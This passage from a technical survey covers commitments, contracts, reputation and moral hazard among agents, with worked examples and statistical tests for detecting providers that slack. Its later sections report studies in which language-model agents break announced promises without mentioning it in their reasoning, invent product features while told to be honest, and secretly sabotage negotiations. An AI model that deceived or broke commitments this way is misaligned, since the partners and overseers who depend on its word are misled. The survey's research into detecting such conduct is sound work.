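In one example, a buyer needs a job done. The buyer may find another seller, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller may find another buyer, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 110. The buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the seller expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both. They instead sign a leveled contract at a price of 52.5, which the buyer can leave by paying a penalty of 26.25 and the seller by paying 30. Each then learns its own outside price, and they announce simultaneously whether they are leaving. If both leave,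 both pay their penalties.

The next table gives their decisions and the resulting joint gain, compared with signing nothing.

| How the agents decide | Buyer leaves if its outside price is below | Seller leaves if its outside price is above | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leaves whenever paying the penalty beats staying | 26.25 | 82.50 | 12.10 |
| Each also considers that the other may leave | 20.50 | 90.24 | 9.87 |
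| A planner who sees both prices decides for them | n/a | n/a | 15.15 |

In this example, strategic breach costs the pair 2.23, but the contract still gives them almost two thirds of the possible gain. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to 44.94, and the seller's expected income rises from 55 to 59.81.

The loss comes from agents keeping contracts they should leave. Suppose the buyer finds a price of 22 elsewhere and the seller finds one of 88. Either would do better by leaving and paying the penalty than by staying, but each stays, hoping the other will leave. They therefore carry out the contract and together lose 66.

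Despite this, Sandholm and Lesser prove that agents can sometimes agree on a leveled contract when no binding contract would suit both, as in this example. They also prove that for any binding contract, some leveled contract gives both agents a higher expected payoff, provided that outside prices have limits and there is some chance that one agent's outside price is better than the other's average one.

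Their proof of the second result is constructive. For the case in which the buyer may find a good price, it has four steps:

1. Set the seller's penalty so high that the seller never leaves. The buyer then has no reason to wait for it to do so.
2. Raise the price slightly above the binding price.
3. Set the buyer's penalty so that the seller receives this higher price on average, whether or not the buyer leaves. The seller is now better off in both cases.
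4. The buyer leaves only when its outside price is lower than what the seller can expect to earn elsewhere. If the increase in price is small enough, what the buyer saves in those cases more than covers it.

Only one agent can leave, so the proof avoids the problem of strategic breach rather than solving it. This makes the guarantee more robust but also more modest, because the seller gives up the chance to take a much better offer.

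The rules for leaving also affect how reluctant agents are to leave. If the agents announce their decisions in turn, the second has no reason to be strategic, but the first is even more reluctant to leave. If neither pays when both leave, both are less reluctant. Sandholm and Zhou found that all these rules give the same expected total if neither agent minds risk and the agents choose the best price and penalties for each rule. For agents that do mind risk, the results can differ.

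### A penalty or a probability

Good-faith fulfilment does not let a provider leave a commitment by compensating the recipient. In the example with offers from 0 to 10, suppose the provider could always deliver if it chose to, and had promised to do so with probability 0.9. It could leave for offers above 9, the best tenth, and would owe nothing. But it would have to refuse an offer of 8.5, even if it were willing to pay for the recipient's loss. The joint gain would be 0.25, instead of the 0.45 it would be if the provider could pay to leave.

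On the other hand, the recipient can't tell from a penalty what will happen. Suppose that outside offers range up to 20 instead of 10. With a penalty of 3, the provider now leaves 65% of the time. A recipient that only wants a reward of 3 doesn't mind, because it gets 3 either way. But a recipient that has itself promised a delivery to a third agent would have planned for a failure rate of 30%, and may fail to deliver far more often than it said it would. A promise of 0.7 would still have held, because a provider acting in good faith isn't allowed to leave more often just because the offers have improved.

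Penalties therefore suit agents that trade in money and can state their losses. A promised probability is more useful when the recipient has to make a plan that depends on the result, or when no payment would make up for the recipient's loss. The agents can also use both, with one agent promising a minimum probability of success and still paying a penalty if it fails.

### When an agreement is worth arranging

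Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and their collaborators study cases where arranging an agreement reduces the agents' payoffs, unlike the contracts discussed so far. They use evolutionary game theory, which models a population of agents that repeatedly play a game with different partners, while strategies that earn more become more common. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) finds substantial cooperation when the reduction in payoff is within certain limits.

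A simplified version with two strategies, committer and faker, shows why the compensation matters. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner b. A committer proposes an agreement before each game and pays an arrangement cost of ε, which it splits with its partner if both are committers. An agent that breaks the agreement pays its partner compensation of δ. A faker never proposes agreements, but accepts them and then breaks them.

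| Agent | Earns when it meets a committer | Earns when it meets a faker |
|---|---|---|
| Committer | b − 1 − ε/2 | δ − 1 − ε |
| Faker | b − δ | 0 |

If the population is half committers and half fakers, committers earn more than fakers when δ > 1 + ¾ε. With an arrangement cost ε of 0.4, the compensation δ must exceed 1.3. The benefit b cancels out, so larger gains from cooperation do not make up for compensation that is too low.

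The arrangement cost must also be limited because of another kind of free-rider, an agent that accepts and keeps agreements but never proposes them. When it meets a committer, it avoids the ε/2 a second committer would contribute to that cost. If these free-riders replace the committers, nobody proposes agreements, and plain defectors can exploit the free-riders. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* studies a population that includes all these strategies.

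*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, which summarises this line of research, reports that agreements made in advance support cooperation better than punishment afterwards, despite their cost. It also says that compensation should be high enough "but without being too high". The calculation above has no upper limit, so the reason for one must be something the calculation leaves out. One possible reason is that agents sometimes break agreements by mistake, and large penalties would then punish honest agents.

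*Words are not Wind* (2023) adds reputation to the model. In its simulations, cooperation evolved in almost every case where the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the agreement. Cooperation was somewhat less common, however, when benefits were very high and arrangements cost very little. The paper suggests this is because some strategies enter agreements only with good partners. Among defectors, these strategies act like defectors and avoid the arrangement cost, so defection can spread.

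Mistakes matter more when the same agents meet again. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) finds that after an agreement fails, agents tend to take revenge by defecting in the remaining rounds. The agreement can survive even frequent mistakes if an agent can apologise by giving up enough of its own payoff to show sincerity. A provider with an unreliable switch could use such an apology, since it will sometimes fail even when it acts in good faith.

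Later studies extend these models beyond cooperation dilemmas. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) applies them to coordination problems, and *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) has a third party organise the agreements for a fixed fee. All of these results come from simulated populations with a short list of strategies, so they are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for particular values of ε or δ.

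### Promises that depend on each other

The recipient must also decide whether to pay first, and the provider must decide whether to open the gate first. Suppose they choose at the same time, meet only once, and have agreed on a payment of 3.5. Each cell gives the provider's gain, then the recipient's.

| Provider's choice | Recipient pays | Recipient does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Acts to open the gate | 0.5, 0.5 | −3, 4 |
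| Ignores the gate | 3.5, −3.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, each does better by not keeping its side, so both end up with nothing.

Agents whose interests differ can use conditional commitments. Each agent hands its decision to a device, such as a computer program, that will cooperate only if the other agent's device will too. Such conditions can be circular, because "I will if you will" doesn't determine whether either agent acts. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a model that avoids this problem and keeps commitment voluntary. It proves that agents can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in a two-player game, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone.

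The theorem shows that agents can cooperate without meeting repeatedly, but it doesn't predict what they will agree on, so they still have to bargain. In the table, they could each gain 0.5, or they could agree that the provider always opens the gate and the recipient pays six times in seven, which gives the whole gain of 1 to the recipient. Staying with no deal is also an equilibrium.

Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, trace the idea to a 2004 model by Tennenholtz in which computer programs examine one another before choosing their actions. They note that others have extended it to agents with private information. For agents that cannot show each other their programs, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists other ways to make an agreement hold, including reputation, legal contracts, and smart contracts, which are programs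 that carry out the terms automatically.

### Binding contracts among learning agents

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents that learn by trial and error can sign this kind of automatic contract. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the agents can still act as they like, but the rule changes their rewards.

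They illustrate this with another Prisoner's Dilemma and a contract under which a defector pays its partner 1.5.

| Outcome | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −3 for the other | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

With the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any transfer above 1 would have this effect. Both agents want to sign because without it they would both defect and get −2.

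Their theorem covers any game in which all agents see the full state and the contract can depend on everyone's actions. If the agents can write a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium in which nobody relies on empty threats produces the highest possible total reward. But the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain and leaves the others as well off as if they had refused. At the gate, a provider that proposed the contract would charge 4. Christoffersen and colleagues see no problem with this for a fleet of robots but call it clearly unfair in other settings.

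The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, each agent decides how much to invest in a common fund that returns 20%. In a group of four, an agent that invests 1 gets back only 0.3 of that, so selfish agents invest nothing, although each would gain 0.2 if everyone invested 1. In another game, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. An agent would never sign a plain promise to clean, since it would get nothing in return, but it will clean if another agent gives it some reward for each polluted square it cleans.

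They compared contracts with agents that learned selfishly, agents that could give each other gifts, and a central controller trained to maximise their total reward. They report that their training method performed nearly as well as the central controller, or better, in complex games such as Cleanup. A fully trained controller cannot do worse than the separate agents, so where contracts did better, the controller had probably not finished learning. The comparison therefore shows that contracts can make learning easier, but not that they are better than central planning.

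### Language models as negotiators

The agents in these experiments chose from contracts the researchers had defined. Language models can write their own contracts, and two studies from 2026 tested how well they do it.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play a board game in pairs. Each player crosses a 4 × 4 board by giving up a chip of the right colour for each square. It earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. The players hold different colours, so on many boards they need each other's chips.

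Without contracts, the players could only make non-binding promises to pay for each other's moves, and they broke 32% of these promises. Across six models and 80 boards, they earned 77% of the highest possible joint reward this way, and 89% when they could negotiate a contract that a program enforced.

The form of the contract affected how often both players reached the goal. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both succeeded in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with a contract in code, and 46% with an agreement in ordinary language that another model interpreted at each turn. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but usually not quite enough. Players with an agreement in ordinary language were less willing to make the extra trades they still needed, and often cited the agreement as the reason.

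On other boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not. This resembles the provider and the recipient at the gate, because the stronger player gives up 5 points per chip while the weaker one gains far more by finishing. Although the stronger player could have asked for a lot in return, it did no better than before with contracts about squares, while the weaker player's reward rose by 68%. In almost half of these contracts, the two players covered the same number of squares. When the players could bargain over points, the contracts were often one-sided, and in 39% of cases only one player received any points. A stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average, roughly as bargaining theory predicts.

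Most of these results come from one game per board for each model, and each model played only against copies of itself. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also older than those in the second study.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on supply contracts. A customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments for the next 11 weeks, in up to 50 rounds. Only the caterer knows how likely its ingredients are to spoil, get lost or become more expensive. Sajja and Zimmermann treat a contract much as Durfee and Singh treat a commitment, as a restriction to policies that satisfy its terms with at least a given probability, here 0.95.

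The models agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but the agreements were not reliably good deals. Only 77.4% of the contracts met the 0.95 standard, and 15.1% left at least one side worse off than no deal, even assuming both sides complied unless the other broke the terms first. Uncertainty caused the poor results. In one environment with large random changes, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple rule that starts with a high demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches could find mutually beneficial contracts there without revealing any private information.

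Although the caterer knew that a delivery was likely to fall short, none of the models' contracts included terms for this, such as a lower payment, a substitute dish, or making up the shortfall later. The models included such terms when Sajja and Zimmermann told them to, but this hardly raised the chance that the caterer could satisfy the contract. The models seem to have had more trouble estimating a contract's value under uncertainty than wording it. In separate tests of whether models keep contracts, they broke the terms in 16% to 90% of games against a partner that complied, depending on the model and its role.

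## What visible outcomes reveal about hidden decisions

A recipient that finds the gate shut can't tell whether the robot tried the switch twice and failed both times or gave up after one try. At the end of *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, Durfee and Singh leave open how an agent can earn trust when others see only the outcomes of its decisions.

A record of many promises helps show whether a provider is slacking, because a provider that slacks fails more often. The recipient still has to work out how many promises it needs to see, and which kinds of bad faith the record doesn't reveal.

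### What one outcome is worth

Suppose a provider always promises to deliver with probability 0.9. An honest provider's policy delivers with that probability, while a slack provider's policy delivers with probability 0.8. The slack provider fails twice as often, so one failure doubles the odds that the provider is slack. One success multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, so it takes about six successes to cancel one failure.

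If the recipient starts out believing that one provider in ten is slack, a single failure raises the probability that its provider is slack to 18% and a single success lowers it to 9%, so neither outcome comes close to proving whether the provider is slack.

Ten promises are too few to distinguish an honest provider from a slack one reliably. An honest provider has a 7% chance of keeping seven or fewer, and a slack one has a 32% chance. An observer who accused every provider with such a record would miss two thirds of the slack ones. If one provider in ten is slack, about two thirds of the accused would be honest.

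### How many promises it takes

An observer can choose in advance how often it is willing to be wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider and wants an 80% chance of catching a slack one. If p is the promised probability and q is the slack provider's true rate, the normal approximation gives the number of promises it needs:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

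The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the formula gives 8.3², or about 69 promises. This approximation slightly underestimates the number needed. An exact calculation shows that an observer who accuses after 12 or more failures in 69 promises will accuse 4% of honest providers and catch 75% of slack ones.

| Promised probability | True rate | Promises needed |
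|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | about 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | about 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | about 250 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | about 790 |

The first row fits the robot that promises 0.9 but tries its switch only once. The most reliable promises are the hardest to check because they are rarely broken. In both the second and last rows, the provider fails twice as often as it should, but failures are so rare in the last row that the observer needs over ten times as many promises to notice.

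A poor record shows that the promises were too strong, but it doesn't show why. The sincere robot with the faulty switch opens the gate with probability 0.64, so its record will look worse than that of the robot that tries a good switch once and leaves. *Empty Commitments* describes a more extreme case, in which a language-model agent promises something its deployment gives it no way to do. For example, it may promise to act on an event that will happen after it has stopped running. Such a promise is defective from the moment the agent makes it. A recipient that only has to choose which way to walk doesn't need to know why the promises failed, but anyone who wants to correct the fault does.

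### Checking after every promise

The figure of 69 assumes that the observer fixes the number of promises beforehand and tests the record once. A recipient that deals with the same provider every day will want to test it each time. If it repeats a 5% test after every promise, it will eventually accuse almost every honest provider, because each test is another chance to mistake bad luck for slack.

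One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. The observer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It doubles the stake after each failure and multiplies it by 8/9 after each success. Against an honest provider this is a fair game, since

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the observer plays. The observer can therefore check the stake after every promise and accuse the provider only if it reaches 20. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) describes the general method, in which the observer stops when the stake reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of a false accusation to at most α. Against a provider whose true rate is 0.8, the stake takes between 67 and 84 promises on average to reach 20.

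An observer using this test can accuse a provider but never clear one. Abraham Wald's older sequential test, described in *Safe Testing* (2019), uses the same running product but adds a lower limit at which the observer stops and clears the provider. For the error rates above, the observer accuses the provider if the product reaches 0.8/0.05 = 16 and clears it if the product falls to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Reaching a verdict takes about 43 promises on average if the provider is slack and 37 if it is honest. Both averages are well below 69, although an individual case can take much longer.

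### Promises of different strengths

Few providers promise the same probability every time. To combine different promises, the observer can score each one as 1 if the provider delivers and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the promised probability, and add up the results:

Z = Σ (outcome − promised probability)

If each promise is good, given everything that happened before the provider made it, each term averages at least zero. An honest provider's total can still fall below zero through bad luck, but the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how far it is likely to fall after n promises:

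Pr(Z ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t ≈ 1.22 × √n, an allowance of about 12 for 100 promises. Suppose the agent promises its operator 50 analyses with probability 0.95 and 50 quicker ones with probability 0.5. An honest agent should deliver 72.5 of these on average, so the operator has grounds for suspicion if it delivers 60 or fewer.

The inequality holds for any mixture of strengths, but it is conservative. For 100 promises of strength 0.9, it flags the provider only if the provider kept 77 or fewer, whereas an exact calculation for independent promises would do so at 84 or fewer. Detecting a provider whose true rate is 0.8 would take about 244 promises with the inequality, compared with 69 with the exact calculation.

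Adding up the results for all the analyses can also hide a problem. Suppose the agent delivers the 0.95 analyses only 80% of the time and the 0.5 analyses 65% of the time. The shortfall and the surplus cancel, and Z stays near zero. But the operator made no backup for the 0.95 analyses, so those failures do her more harm. She should test the strong promises separately.

Weather forecasters face a similar problem, because they also state many different probabilities and see one outcome for each. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests of their forecasts based on the betting principle. The comparison is only partial, because a forecaster who says 0.5 for events that happen 65% of the time is making a mistake, while a provider that promises 0.5 and delivers 65% of the time has done more than it promised.

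### What a good record can hide

A provider that could deliver with probability 0.9 may promise only 0.6 and deliver exactly that. It keeps its promises and meets the formal definition of good faith, but the recipient at location 3 gains only 0.2 from a promise of 0.6 about time 2, compared with 2.3 from a promise of 0.9. Testing whether promises were kept cannot detect this, because the record doesn't show what the provider could have promised.

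*Promises Kept, Promises Broken*, by Simari, Broecheler, Subrahmanian and Kraus, treats a promise as something both sides have agreed to. It deals with the problem by assuming that a passenger would probably refuse an airline that promised to land at 9:00 when it could promise 8:15. This is reasonable if the passenger knows how long the flight takes or can choose another airline, but a recipient that has only one provider and knows nothing about the task has no basis for refusing. Agents can also inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns. Comparing a provider's promises with those of others in the same position would expose some of this, as long as the others aren't doing it too.

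**Shocks that hit many promises at once.** Suppose a provider makes ten promises each morning, and on one day in ten a power cut ruins them all, so each promise has a 0.9 chance of being kept. The provider has a 10% chance of failing all ten on its first day, but an observer who treats the promises as independent would calculate that chance as one in ten billion and conclude that the provider is a fraud. The observer should count each day as a single observation. For 100 promises over ten days, this raises the allowance below zero from 12 to 39, so an honest provider could keep as few as 52 of its 100 promises without raising the alarm. Adding more promises on the same day hardly helps the observer judge the provider's honesty, but comparing it with other providers that had the same power cut might.

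**Effort can vary with the stakes.** Suppose a provider makes 100 promises, each with a stated 0.9 probability of being kept. It always keeps the 90 trivial ones but keeps the ten important ones only half of the time. It keeps about 95 in total, five more than an honest provider would on average. An observer who knows which promises were important can test those alone. The probability of keeping six or fewer of the ten is 1.3% for an honest provider and 83% for this one.

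That works only if there are enough important promises to test. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, but nothing in the ratings had pointed to fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe a reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through one large fraud.

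### Scores that count successes and failures

Most reputation systems produce a score instead of a verdict. In the beta reputation system, an agent with r good outcomes and s bad ones has the score

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the expected chance of a good outcome next time, for an observer who at first considered every success rate equally likely. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail let feedback be partly good and partly bad, and give less weight to feedback from people with poor reputations. They also suggest giving more weight to valuable transactions, which would make it harder to build a reputation on trivial sales.

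The score estimates how likely the agent is to deliver, but doesn't factor in the likelihood the agent itself stated. The next table gives average results for three providers that have each made 100 promises.

| Provider | Promised | True rate | Beta score | Total of outcomes minus promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with an easy task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Slack, with an easy task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.79 | −10 |
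| Honest, with a hard task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The beta score ranks the slack provider far above the one that was honest about a hard task. That ranking is useful to a recipient that only wants the gate open, but it misleads a recipient that will rely on the next stated probability, because only the honest provider's stated probabilities are accurate.

Jøsang and Ismail also include a forgetting factor, since agents change. With a factor of 0.9, each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, so the whole record never weighs more than ten outcomes. In the long run, the score of an honest provider with a true rate of 0.9 averages 0.83 and typically varies by about 0.06, while the score of one with a true rate of 0.8 averages 0.75 and varies by about 0.08. These ranges overlap so much that an observer can't tell the two providers apart from one look at the score. An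 observer that forgets quickly will notice a large change in behaviour soon after it happens but will never detect moderate slack.

Wang and Singh's *Evidence-Based Trust* (2010) uses the same kind of evidence but adds a second number, certainty. An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones has a trust value of 0.8, and so does one with 80 and 20, but the second value is more certain. For a fixed number of outcomes, certainty falls as good and bad become more evenly mixed. *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System* explains the idea with a bin of black and white balls. Certainty about the chance of drawing white is 0 for somebody who knows nothing about the bin and 1 for somebody who knows exactly how many balls are white, even though the next draw is random.

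A recipient can use certainty to tell whether a low score reflects a poor provider or a short record, but certainty describes only the outcomes. A provider whose promises succeed half the time may be honest about that rate. However certain an observer is of the 0.5 score, it can't recognize that honesty without also knowing what the provider promised.

### How well and how promptly

The measure in *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* captures more of each outcome. It converts the distance d between what an agent promised and what it did into a degree of fulfilment, e⁻ᵈ, which is 1 for a perfect delivery and approaches 0 as d grows. The recipient chooses the distance function, so a fish shop can penalise early deliveries as well as late ones. The agent's overall score is an average that gives recent promises more weight.

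Simari and colleagues tested the measure on 20 years of records covering more than 117 million US flights. They treated each flight as a promise to arrive on time. A flight 18 minutes late had a degree of fulfilment of about 0.82 under their main distance function and 0.45 under a harsher one. They then used records from 1988 to 2006 to predict the 2007 scores of eight airlines. They made one set of predictions by assuming that each airline would match its past average, and another by extending its past trend in a straight line.

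The trend was closer than the past average to the actual score for every airline, with an average error of 0.017 compared with 0.025. Simari and colleagues say the errors were under 0.03 in almost all cases. This is true of the trend, whose error was under 0.03 for seven of the eight airlines, but the past average met that threshold for only four.

They conclude that their measures have strong predictive power, but this is hard to judge because the airlines' actual scores were so similar, ranging only from 0.877 to 0.935. Guessing 0.903, the 2007 average, for all eight would have given an average error of 0.015, smaller than the trend's. That guess needs hindsight, but it shows that a small error is weak evidence of predictive power here. The method did only moderately well at identifying the more reliable airlines, which is a better test. It picked the best one correctly, but the airline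 it ranked last came third. Both methods also gave scores that were too high for most airlines, as one would expect if something made 2007 a bad year for all of them.

The measure scores only outcomes, so an airline that waits out a storm gets the same score as one that schedules too few pilots if their delays are equally long. The flight database records who was responsible for delays and cancellations, which could be used to separate the two cases, but the reported distance functions use only the length of the delay.

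### Trust inferred from commitments

It would be unfair to trust an agent less for failing to do something it never promised. Kalia, Zhang and Singh (2013), in *Trustworthy Decision Making via Commitments*, describe a merchant who doesn't answer a request for a price. The customer has reason to trust the merchant less only if the merchant had committed to giving a price. Kalia et al. therefore update trust when a commitment changes state.

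Suppose a buyer commits to paying if a seller delivers. Delivery makes the buyer trust the seller more, and payment makes the seller trust the buyer more. If the buyer cancels after delivery, the seller's trust falls, but if the buyer cancels before delivery, it stays the same. Trust also doesn't change if the seller releases the buyer. If the buyer passes the duty to somebody else who fails to pay, the seller trusts both of them less.

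Kalia and colleagues tested these rules on two sets of messages. Nine graduate students rated the first, an invented insurance case with seven agents and 90 messages, by scoring how much each agent should trust the others on a scale from 0 to 1. Six people rated the second, which contained 5,487 sentences from the emails of an employee at Enron, the American energy company. A classifier picked out the commitments, and the researchers then fitted the size of each trust update to each rater separately.

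| Messages | Median error, updates fitted to the rater | Median error, three fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance case | 0.26 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| Enron emails | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

Fitted updates were more accurate than fixed ones, as expected. The error of 0.26 is large, since always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 if the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The Enron result is more accurate, but in both cases the method predicts how much trust human readers think is deserved. Neither test measures whether the agents with high scores later kept their promises.

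The method comes closer to judging conduct than a plain count of good and bad outcomes does, because it accounts for who owed what and whether the duty was still in force. But it doesn't measure good faith, so the seller's trust in the buyer falls by the same amount whether the buyer refused to pay or a bank lost the payment.

In all of these models, agents still need trust as well as commitments. Munindar Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, points out that the recipient of a commitment can rationally act on the promise only if it trusts the provider. He also separates what one agent trusts another to do from the rules for calculating how much trust the other agent deserves.

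### Reputation among AI agents

Some recent proposals for AI agents use the simplest kind of reputation score. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent's reputation is a moving average of its performance on past tasks, and agents with higher scores are more likely to get new tasks. The moving average lets an agent recover from old mistakes. But an honest agent that is unlucky early on will get fewer tasks, and so fewer chances to correct its record.

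*AgentReputation* (2026), a design for agents that write and review software, ties an agent's reputation to the kind of work it did and how that work was verified. An agent that is reliable at small fixes would then not automatically get credit for security audits. This should help when effort varies between kinds of task, but the design still has no settled way to measure how strong a verification is or to start a newcomer's record.

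Sometimes an observer can't even see the outcomes clearly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where language models write product listings. Models competing for sales invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when told to be honest. The platform never learns which claims are false and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake. It therefore estimates how many complaints an honest seller attracts, adds a margin, and counts only the complaints above that level.

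This allowance has the same purpose as the one for an honest provider's bad luck, but it doesn't depend on the number of buyers. It makes the system fair to honest sellers with many buyers but not to those with few, although Yang and colleagues say the system is fair to honest sellers by construction. With their allowance of 7.5%, a seller with 20 buyers goes over the limit as soon as two complain. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, this happens to an honest seller in about a quarter of rounds. Their model also assumes that buyers scrutinise highly rated sellers less, so a good reputation reduces the evidence that could correct it.

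In other settings, observers can see some of the decisions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects. A deal needed four votes, and one agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. The others saw its votes and stated reasons but could not directly tell sabotage from hard bargaining. After each project, the agents counted one another's good and bad behaviour, and a version of the beta formula turned the counts into scores.

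With this method, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments in the main experiment, where guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The votes clearly contained more information than the failure of a negotiation, which alone would have implicated everyone equally. But the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to every agent's starting score of 0.5, while honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. An agent could therefore use the scores to tell the saboteur from partners with a good record, but not from a newcomer.

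Another scoring method, a fixed list of behaviours, led to the same kind of error as the ten-promise test. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used it, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from agents it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals. Most were on proposals from honest agents that bargained hard.

Accurate scores also did little good unless the agents were told how to use them. In one setting, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations with no scores, 35.5% with beta scores alone, and 68.5% with beta scores and instructions on how to use them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost nothing from the instructions. Both are older models, and the result may not hold for their successors.

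Researchers can also record what an agent plans before it acts. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played repeated games in which each agent planned privately, announced an action, and then acted. An agent fully controls which action it takes, so a single deviation, unlike a shut gate, is enough to show that it broke its announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the deviations were already in the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another, so a clean record in the first would not have predicted its behavior in the second.

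Reading an agent's plans doesn't always reveal a broken promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), by most of the same researchers, tested nine models in six one-shot games and found that agents deviated from their public promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models did so with no mention in their reasoning or elsewhere that they were breaking a promise, so an observer would have to compare the promise with the action.

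## Incentives, inspection and certification when decisions are hidden

A recipient that deals with a provider only once or a few times can't wait for 69 promises to learn whether the provider is slacking. The definition of good faith in *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* doesn't help either, because Durfee and Singh assume the provider already has an incentive to be trustworthy. The recipient can try to create that incentive, rely on the provider's word, or find a way to examine the provider's decisions.

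### Paying for results

Economists call the recipient's problem hidden action, or moral hazard. One party depends on what another does, but sees only the result, which also depends on luck. An insurer, for example, sees its customers' accidents but not how carefully they drive.

Suppose the robot has promised an open gate at time 2 with probability 0.9, and each try costs it 1. If the first try fails, the robot would rather leave than try again. The recipient can make a second try worthwhile by paying a bonus for an open gate. Since the second try works with probability 0.7, the bonus must be at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the robot doesn't mind risk, the recipient can lower the robot's fixed pay by the average bonus, and the arrangement costs the recipient no more than paying for the tries directly.

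Hidden action costs the recipient more if the provider dislikes risk. Suppose a provider values a payment at its square root, so each extra unit of money matters less to it than the last. The provider can work, which lowers its satisfaction by 1 and opens the gate with probability 0.9, or slack, which opens the gate with probability 0.8. It could get a satisfaction of 9 elsewhere. If the recipient could see the provider working, it could pay a flat 100, since √100 − 1 = 9. If the recipient sees only the gate, the cheapest contract that makes working worthwhile pays 121 for an open gate and 1 for a shut one, or 109 on average. The recipient gets the same effort either way, and the extra 9 compensates the provider for the one-in-ten chance that it works but the gate stays shut.

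Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how pay should depend on the available evidence. If the recipient doesn't mind risk, the best contract satisfies

1 / U′(s) = λ + μ × (fₐ / f)

Here s is the pay after a given result, and U′(s) is the value to the provider of one more unit of money at that pay. f is the probability of that result, and fₐ is how fast that probability rises with effort. λ and μ are constants, with μ positive. A provider that dislikes risk should therefore get more after results that effort makes more likely, and less after results that suggest low effort.

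The same formula shows how to use other evidence. Suppose power cuts keep the gate shut 5% of the time, whatever the provider does, and both agents can see whether there was one.

| Result | Chance if the provider works | Chance if it slacks | Best pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open | 0.90 | 0.80 | 110.8 |
| Gate shut, power cut | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Gate shut, no power cut | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

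The average payment falls from 109 to 104.7, so knowing about power cuts removes almost half of the extra cost. Holmström gives a similar example of a repairman who earns more if the machine failed because of a part outside his control.

His main theorem is that an extra signal can make both parties better off if and only if it is informative, meaning that it reveals something about effort that the result alone does not. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the effort. The signal is uninformative if their joint probability splits into

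f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

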